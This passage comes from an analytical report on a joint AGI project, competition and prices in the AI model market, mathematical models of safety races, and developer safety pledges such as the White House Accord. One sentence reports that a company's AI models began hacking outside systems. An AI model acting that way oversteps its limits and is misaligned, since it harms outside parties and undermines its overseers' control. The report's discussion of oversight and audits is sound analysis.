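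The voting rules gave the United States a majority, but it could not make every decision alone. It began with 60.1 percent of the votes, based on telephone traffic, and could never fall below 50.5 percent under the first agreement, so nothing could pass against its wishes. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percent. The other members held 39.9 percent, so blocking one of these decisions took more than 27.4 percent, or over two-thirds of the non-American votes. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not prevent it.

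In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. The United States had expected to lose influence under that agreement and accepted the loss.

It might not do so with AI. Satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries, so Washington needed its partners' consent for as long as the system ran. A frontier model can run entirely in American data centres. The allies would still have some power, since the project would need Dutch lithography machines and, for now, Taiwanese chips. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. But cutting off new chips would not stop the ones already installed, which can last about six years, and a dispute over a dangerous model could be over in weeks.

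Intelsat's monopoly also faded as it faced competition from domestic satellite systems from the 1970s, then from regional ones, and then from fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001. A joint AI project might keep its monopoly longer if its members also decided who could buy advanced chips, as they might under Belfield's agreement. But that control would also make the project hard to replace if it were badly run.

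Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* accepts a monopoly on developing AGI, provided the project also stops the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Its author thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that did both. Votes for allies are meant to guard against dictatorship, whereas a purely American project would rely on American institutions for this. The proposal is tentative, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which collects this research, describes most of it as work in progress that the organisation does not currently plan to continue.

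Belfield's stages would let allied governments learn more before taking the largest risk. A pilot could show whether they can share the cost of a training run and keep its weights secure, while private laboratories continue to compete and check each other's work. If the pilot failed, the partners could close it at modest cost. Merging the remaining projects into it would be much harder to reverse, because the rival teams would have broken up and their computers would belong to the joint project.

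## What market competition does for prices and access

Merging the leading laboratories would end the competition between them, so it matters how much customers benefit from that competition. A market is competitive when customers can switch, new firms can enter and other firms can overtake the leader. Having several firms is not enough, because three companies that charge the same price and never lose a customer to each other hardly compete.

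The market for models looks competitive by that standard, at least among software developers. Vercel, an American software company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' programs to many models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1 percent in April 2026 to about a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40 percent to 11 percent. Models added to the gateway within the previous six months handled 81 percent of July's tokens.

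Supporters of market competition expect it to widen access. It can do so only if it pushes prices down towards cost and gives customers a real choice of models, and if customers switch when a rival makes a better offer.

### How fast prices have fallen

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices that developers had charged for their models between 2020 and early 2026. Du sorted the models into three tiers by the price of a million input tokens (the text a customer sends): economy, below $0.50; mid-range, from $0.50 to $5; and flagship, above $5. For each tier, Du fitted a curve of the form

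P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt),

where P₀ is the starting price, t is the time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The price then halves every ln 2 / λ years. For economy models λ was 0.629, so prices halved about every 1.1 years. Mid-range prices halved every 1.55 years, and flagship prices showed no clear trend.

Prices halve about 2.7 times in three years at the economy rate, so a model that cost $1.00 at the start would cost about 15 cents at the end. At the mid-range rate, it would cost 26 cents.

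These rates are rough. The curve explains only 19 percent of the variation in economy prices and 31 percent of the variation in mid-range prices. Du had no sales data, so a model that few people bought counts as much as a popular one. The tiers are a bigger problem, because a model whose price drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier and no longer pulls its average down. Du also lists GPT-4 as a flagship but uses its 2023 price of $30 as an early point in the mid-range trend, followed by successors at $10, $5 and $2. Sorting those models differently could change both results.

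Prices have fallen much faster for customers whose needs stay the same. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens. Less than two years later, Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better on most benchmarks.

### Whether rivalry brought them down

Falling prices don't prove that competition is working. If a model becomes cheaper to run, its developer can cut the price and keep the same profit margin.

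Du found that the pattern of prices changed around May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. OpenAI followed in July with a small model at $0.15. Du treats this as the start of a price war. The timing fits, but DeepSeek's design also reduced costs by running only part of the model for each token. Du's case for market power in the pricing of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, is more convincing. OpenAI charged $15 for it, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du's conclusion that o1's price reflected market power is probably right, although it depends on DeepSeek not selling at a loss and R1 not being much cheaper to run.

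Open-weight models allow a better test, because several companies can sell the same model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Sixteen companies were selling DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Weighted by use, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86.

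Nagle and Yue attribute most of that gap to competition between hosts. But they had no figures for what closed models cost to run, and among open models the number of hosts correlated only weakly with price (−0.23). Competition between hosts very likely lowers prices, but nobody outside the closed laboratories can say how much of the gap is profit.

### Average prices can fall when no price does

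OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the average price its customers paid per token fell by 84 percent between early January and late November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) puts the fall at $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens and attributes a third of it to caching, which lets a host charge much less for text the model has already processed. It attributes 28 percent to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 16 percent to a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. Most of the fall therefore came from changes in what customers bought.

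Let s be the share of tokens that go to open models, and let p and k be the prices of open and closed models. The average price is

s × p + (1 − s) × k.

At Nagle and Yue's prices of $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, the average price is $1.53 when open models account for 20 percent of tokens. If their share rises to 78 percent, the average falls by 62 percent to $0.59, although neither kind of model has become cheaper.

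Customers' switch to cheaper models also lowered the average price on Vercel's gateway, which fell by 13.6 percent in July but would have stayed almost flat with June's mix of models. In June, the average was flat even though the price per token of closed frontier models rose by about 12 percent, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the average fell by another 23.2 percent in August.

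Customers who switch to a cheaper model that meets their needs save money. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that American businesses paid 41 percent less per token in September 2026 than in March. But a customer who needs the best model has gained much less from competition than this average suggests.

### Cheap work has the most choice

About 1.8 new models a day appeared on OpenRouter in 2026, and the number of companies hosting models there rose from 78 to 131. This gave customers a wide choice of models for tasks such as sorting emails or summarising documents. Customers who wanted a coding agent also had many models to choose from, but Anthropic collected more than 80 percent of what Vercel's customers spent on coding agents in July.

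That began to change during the summer. Vercel describes Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of the work that closed models had dominated. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these models as for DeepSeek's, so low price was not their only reason for choosing them.

### A snapshot from 2025

Nagle and Yue's data cover May to September 2025, when OpenRouter handled roughly 1 percent of the world's spending on inference through APIs. Their research, the source of the figures Brookings cited, found that closed models had about 80 percent of the use and 96 percent of the revenue. Open models scored about 90 percent as well as closed models did on a test of graduate-level science.

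Some customers seemed to be paying more for weaker models. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. For each closed model on sale each week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less, then calculated the savings if all of the closed model's use had moved to it. Total spending would have fallen by 57 to 80 percent, depending on the test and how they chose the replacement. They applied the middle figure, 70.6 percent, to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion, which gave possible savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

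The $24.8 billion estimate assumes that the other 99 percent of the market resembled OpenRouter, and the $35.1 billion is itself a projection from a survey covering the first half of the year. The saving also does not depend entirely on open models. Nagle and Yue calculated what would happen if the open models were removed and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole market, partly because some closed models were cheap too. The $24.8 billion is therefore better read as the extra money spent by staying with expensive models than as the value of openness.

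### The swing towards open models in 2026

Many customers have since moved. The table's 2025 figures come from Nagle and Yue, and its June and July 2026 figures come from Vercel. The August figures are also Vercel's, as reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and the November figures are OpenRouter's.

| Period | Marketplace | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
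|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| Late November 2026 | OpenRouter | 78% | Just over 25% |

By October, open models also accounted for more than 70 percent of tokens in Vercel's index, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Spending has shifted to open models more slowly because closed models cost much more. Vercel's August shares imply that closed models cost nearly eight times as much per token.

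Open models' share of tokens overstates how many customers have switched to them. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step, so in October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. In November, agents made only 21 percent of the requests but used 79 percent of the tokens. A few companies that run agents on open models can therefore change the share substantially. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model.

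Both marketplaces also attract customers who want to use several models. Their figures leave out people who pay for ChatGPT by the month and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or run an open model on their own machines. Ramp's data on American businesses show a smaller change. Frontier models fell from 53 percent of use in early August to 45 percent by September, though "frontier" is not quite the same category as "closed".

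The swing also casts some doubt on how much customers were overpaying in 2025. OpenRouter says that in January and February 2026 only a few laboratories had models that could work well on their own for long periods, and that open-weight models became good at this later in the year. If so, some customers who ignored a cheaper model with better test scores in 2025 may have had good reason, because the tests did not measure the work they needed done.

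### Why customers stay with dearer models

In July, Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending on Vercel's gateway for 30 percent of the tokens. Its customers paid an average of 4.4 times as much per token as other providers' customers, even though switching models there takes one line of code.

Quality on hard tasks is the simplest explanation. Suppose an expensive model costs e more per task than a cheap one and reduces the chance of failure by d. If a failure costs the customer K, the expensive model is worth buying when

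d × K > e.

A task might cost $1.00 with the expensive model and $0.10 with the cheap one, with failure rates of 5 and 10 percent respectively. The expensive model is worth using if a failure costs more than $18. A mistake that takes a programmer an hour to find easily costs that much, but a badly sorted email costs almost nothing. This fits Vercel's observation that cheap models do bulk work and expensive ones do work where mistakes are costly.

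Switching models also costs money, even though Vercel says that nothing locks its customers in. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model, and besides changing a line of code, it has to test the replacement and perhaps get a security team's approval. If switching costs $20,000 and the new model saves $5,000 a month, the company needs four months to recover the money. Waiting can be sensible when a better model may appear in three months. When K3 arrived, use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly, so customers seem to have used K3 mostly for new work and left their existing systems unchanged.

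Even so, large users experiment with different models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that, among the thousands of teams that sent more than 10 million tokens through the company's gateway in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. It also found no loyalty to particular open-model developers.

Trust also matters, though it is not always well founded. Nagle and Yue point out that a large supplier gives customers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, which a small host may not. Managers may also choose a famous name because nobody will blame them for it. But Nagle and Yue also met organisations that believed a foreign-trained model could pass data to foreign agents even when it ran on an organisation's own machines. Better information could correct that belief and would cost far less than a public model.

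### Whether prices below cost can last

A price can cover the cost of computing each answer but contribute too little towards the cost of training. Developers can sustain such a price for as long as investors cover the difference, as OpenAI's and Moonshot's have. A price that doesn't even cover the computing is harder to sustain, because every new customer adds to the loss. DeepSeek's peak price for output more than quadrupled in August, so the lowest prices may not last.

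Published weights limit how far prices can rise. A host that never paid for training can make a profit at any price above its own running costs, even if the original developer goes bankrupt. Predatory pricing also becomes less attractive, because if a rich company sold at a loss until its rivals closed and then raised its prices, customers could still download the rivals' open models. Closed models don't offer this protection because they may disappear with the company that owns them.

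If competition among hosts pushes the price of an open model down to its running cost, access to that model is at its best, but nothing is left to pay for training the next one. Unless training is funded in another way, developers need some protection from competition. This can come from having a better model, as Anthropic does in coding, or from a licence that charges large hosts, as Moonshot's does.

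In Du's sample of 18 models, a model that cost 1 percent more to train was priced about 0.4 percent higher, but the link was much weaker after accounting for differences between developers. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether customers pay for training or for the better model it produces.

### How bond markets reacted

If open and closed models have different effects on the economy, investors might react differently to news about them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines US bond yields around 47 model releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025. Björkegren estimated how far yields departed from their usual trend from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, accounting for overlap between these windows.

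Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around releases of open ones. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. Corporate bonds moved similarly, while inflation-protected bonds moved less. Neither differences in the models' performance nor the fact that many open models are Chinese seemed to explain the contrast.

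The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from ordinary market movements. The sample is also effectively smaller than 47 releases, because their 31-day windows overlap. They add up to about 1,450 trading days in a period that had only around 700, so many releases share the same market news. If laboratories happened to publish open models when yields were rising for other reasons, the results would look much the same.

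Even if the releases did move the market, the study cannot show why. Investors may expect open models to lead many more companies to borrow and invest, which would support the claim that openness spreads access. They may expect faster growth. They may also think open models make a catastrophe more likely, which would raise interest rates too, because people who doubt they have a future have less reason to save. Björkegren leaves all of these possibilities open. The study is evidence that investors may see open and closed AI differently, but it provides very little evidence about who will be able to use either.

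### Whom the market leaves out

At $0.10 per million tokens, a model can read a 100-page document for about a third of a cent, according to Du. For simple tasks like that, price now excludes few people who have a computer and an internet connection. Agents cost more to run. A job of 100 average agent requests uses 8.6 million tokens, which costs about $1 at the average price of agent requests on OpenRouter in November, or about $10 with a model ten times as expensive. For a software company $10 is trivial, but many people earn less than that in a day.

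Competition also does little for people whose needs bring in little money. Rival companies have a strong reason to make their models better at programming, because programmers' employers pay well for it. They have much less reason to serve speakers of Romansh, which is partly why Switzerland included the language in Apertus. Free chatbots reach far more people than any public model does, but the companies that run them decide how much each person can use them, and users who pay nothing have little influence over that decision.

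Customers who can pay for a model sometimes still can't get it. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June because of American export controls, and although customers could switch to another model, no rival could sell them Fable 5. The following month, Moonshot turned away new subscribers because it was short of computing power.

Many organisations never choose a model themselves. A clinic or a small school usually buys a finished program, and its maker picks the model. If the maker switches to a model that costs a tenth as much, it can lower the clinic's bill or keep the saving. Its choice depends on how many other companies sell software for clinics and how hard it is to move the patient records.

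## Whether competition makes developers cut safety

The competition that lowers prices could also lead developers to take more risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it holds back a model for another month of testing. In a safety race, each developer spends less on safety for fear that another will overtake it, and all may end up taking risks that none wanted.

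Competition makes developers cut safety only if safety work takes time or money, being first brings a large reward, developers bear only part of the harm they cause, and they cannot rely on each other's restraint. Researchers have built several mathematical models of races between developers. The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what determines the winner and whether rivals can respond to each other.

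### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

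A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI wins and works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the follower gets just under s − Δ by overtaking and s × (1 − e) by letting the leader win. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

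s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or chooses complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. The follower could then win with a safety level of 0.2, but it would get the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5) by letting the leader win. Disaster is therefore more likely in close races, but less so if the loser has less to lose.

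More teams usually make the race closer. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. At that µ, the most capable team possible could take every precaution and still beat a reckless team of below-average capability.

| Whose capability each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
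| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous, because this result suggests that laboratories should keep their progress secret. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns that a rival is close can't use that knowledge to punish or reward what the rival does next.

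### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own model improves and less as its rival's does.

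Let k be the yearly growth of profits when both firms race, g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and λ the yearly risk of disaster from racing. Two equally advanced firms that start level with safety knowledge do better by keeping pace with it than by racing when

λ > (1 − g) × k.

If profits grow by 20 percent a year in a race and safety progresses at half of top speed, slowing down to match safety costs the firms 10 percentage points of annual profit growth. Slowing down is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of more than about 10 percent a year.

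One firm might still gain by breaking away while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At levels in between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

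Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. Laboratories often have stronger AI systems internally than the ones they sell, and the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. This finding is the opposite of the 2013 result, and it seems to fit real developers better, because they watch each other constantly and can change their plans.

The finance researcher David Tan (2026) makes a more pessimistic argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In a simplified version, a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system, the chance of catastrophe is p whoever deploys first, a catastrophe would cause each side a loss of D, and succeeding first is worth V. Moving first is then worth (1 − p) × V − p × D, while waiting is worth −p × D. The difference is (1 − p) × V. Because D cancels out, making the catastrophe bigger does not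 deter either side from moving first.

Tan's argument depends on what the rival would do if the firm waited. Waiting gives no protection if the rival will deploy regardless, but it can save both if the rival also wants to avoid disaster and would slow down too, as in the pacing case. The argument therefore fits the last weeks of a race better than the earlier years. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. As remedies, Tan proposes making a careless developer liable for the harm and having the winner share its profits with the losers, which amounts to lowering e in the 2013 model.

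### How much the number of developers matters

Competition policy mostly concerns the number of rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that share a fixed pool of resources and each choose between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect the result to be bad for them on average. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

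Restricting access to computing can backfire in this model. When there are only a few firms, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because the firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful. Presumably the project would have to be close enough to the frontier for those firms to see it as a competitor, and Switzerland's Apertus is not that close.

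Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the race. The paper models the period between AI that automates the programming of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing to spend on making models more capable. A month's delay gives everyone time to learn more about safety, and a laboratory accepts the delay only if it reduces the danger by at least

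N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 percent. A rule that bound every laboratory would leave the odds of winning unchanged, so the industry as a whole would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

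| Arrangement | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three laboratories cut its research to 0.06 percent, the other two would slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk would fall to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Restraint by one company may therefore do some good, but in Gan's model a small cut can also make rivals speed up if the prize is small enough.

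I would be wrong to read the table as a forecast.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The 75 percent probability is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. Gan therefore assumes much of what the model seems to explain. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 25 percent, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, and the model can't reproduce the assumed race when the chance is below about 12 percent. The model also leaves out the money laboratories earn along the way and what customers lose by waiting, which helps to explain why its ideal rule nearly stops research.

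### Where safety wins customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which competition instead leads businesses to spend more on safety. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations costs its agency money, and the agency can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. The model supplier may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

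In both Tsoy's result and Gan's race, firms are trying to take business from rivals. They move faster when being early wins customers, and make their products safer when avoiding accidents wins customers. But Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophes, includes only one model supplier and assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. It therefore supports relying on the market to limit everyday faults, but not to prevent rare disasters.

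Technology executives also say that safety is good for business. Mark Zuckerberg wants customers to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Insurers can strengthen this incentive by charging careless developers more, and courts by awarding damages. Both work best when accidents are common enough to price and victims can show who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. The victims of fake sexual images, for instance, are usually not the developer's customers.

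Damages also can't exceed what a company can pay. Tan calculates that in a two-player race, liability would have to reach 2D, the combined loss to both sides, to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Tan accepts that no court could collect this after an existential disaster, so the threat of liability would have to deter companies beforehand.

### People and language models in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han had pairs of players compete in a simplified AI race. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned a higher immediate payment. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but could lose everything. The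 chance of that loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

These rules make a single unsafe choice very tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points even at the highest risk level, because the chance of losing everything is only 10 percent.

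In the planned comparison, players' behaviour did not clearly differ between the 60 and 90 percent risk levels. In further analysis, players responded to their opponent's last move and chose Unsafe more often when they were behind. The state of the race therefore seems to have influenced them at least as much as the size of the risk, though the finding about being behind is exploratory.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the game, with two to five players. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could respond differently to opponents and to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could repeat the rules but were bad at tracking the score or working out expected payoffs. Changing the labels for the two choices could also change a model's later choices. An Unsafe choice may therefore reflect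 confusion rather than a taste for risk.

Such a game can show whether position and an opponent's behaviour affect decisions when everything else stays the same, but not how often laboratories cut safety, because its designers set the rewards and the players risk only points. The setback also affects only the winner, while the catastrophe in most race models affects everyone.

### What developers have promised

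Some companies' safety policies cover what happens if a rival is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let the company lower its safeguards in a similar situation, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

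These clauses resemble a strategy in the race game that starts with Safe and then copies the opponent. The prospect of being copied can discourage a rival from cutting corners, but one lapse, or a false belief that there has been one, can lead other developers to cut corners too. OpenAI's duty to announce a change helps because outsiders can challenge its reasons. Anthropic's justification, like other arguments based on marginal risk, ignores the cumulative risk.

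In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

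In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can gain from a rule that binds all of them, so a company may sincerely want such a rule while racing as hard as it can. But if every firm slows by the same amount, their order doesn't change, which suits the leader.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it asks for:

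1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

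The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The pact says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, but it creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact lets the companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

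The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. Its audits might still lead to more safety work. In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The risk would fall further if the laboratories did not also race harder, and a common rule with the same share for safety would reduce it to about 4 percent.

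The Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results either. If auditors told the public, or at least the other signatories, how capable each company's internal models were, they would reduce the secrecy that makes pacing hard to sustain. This improvement would be easy to make, although companies would worry about giving away commercial secrets.

Evidence of how developers behave under competitive pressure is still patchy. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This fits the race argument, but managers also ignore warnings in industries with little competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

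### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing between competitors, without asking whether they do any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

An agreement among laboratories to test every model before release looks like an ordinary safety standard, but an agreement to delay releases looks more like competitors limiting supply, and the laboratories could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is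 harmful.

Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, and cites a law firm's concern about the Accord's regular meetings. Gan would treat agreements on research speed and safety differently from agreements on prices or output. Gan also argues that slower research frees computing power for customers, who could use today's AI models more but would wait longer for better ones. The paper's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that customers would gain overall.

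Developers have some lawful ways to slow down. Each can decide to do so on its own, and the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe works without an agreement as long as developers expect their rivals to respond. Congress could also limit every developer's speed, or exempt a narrowly defined safety agreement from antitrust rules. Any exemption should not cover talks about prices and customers, which have nothing to do with safety. Merging into one joint project would remove the need for an agreement between competitors, but it would create a monopoly.

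### Whether open release slows the race

Gan finds that openness could end the race. If every laboratory published its research findings at once, none could get ahead by working faster. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to consider all the added danger. In the model, laboratories then slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

Real releases are far from this ideal. Developers usually publish weights after months of private work and keep some of their research secret, so a head start still benefits them. Gan doesn't consider that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

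Partial openness could make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, if a release cuts the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level also falls from 0.2 to 0.1. But free models also reduce the profit from winning. If that lowers the enmity to 0.5, safety returns to 0.2, and any further drop makes the race safer than it was before the release. The effect of a release therefore depends on whether it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

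Open-weight models also limit how long closed developers can wait without losing their lead. That lead is roughly four months, so if the closed laboratories paused for six months and open-weight developers kept their pace, it would be gone before the pause ended. Open-weight developers might slow down too if they depend on learning from closed models, but nobody has measured how much they depend on them. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu did not sign the Accord, and an American speed limit would not bind them without an agreement with China.

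## Concentration of market share, of bottlenecks and of political power

The results of the race models depend heavily on the number of developers, but that number is a poor guide to who controls AI. People who warn about concentration may mean that a few firms make most of the sales, that many firms depend on a supplier they can't replace, or that a small group could use AI to take over a government. One kind of concentration can fall while another rises. For example, a new laboratory that rents its chips from Amazon spreads sales among more developers but gives Amazon another customer that can't easily leave.

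### Market share

Economists usually measure concentration of sales with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 2,500, while four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent score 5,200, because squaring gives large firms more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

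Du calculated the index for companies that sell access to language models.

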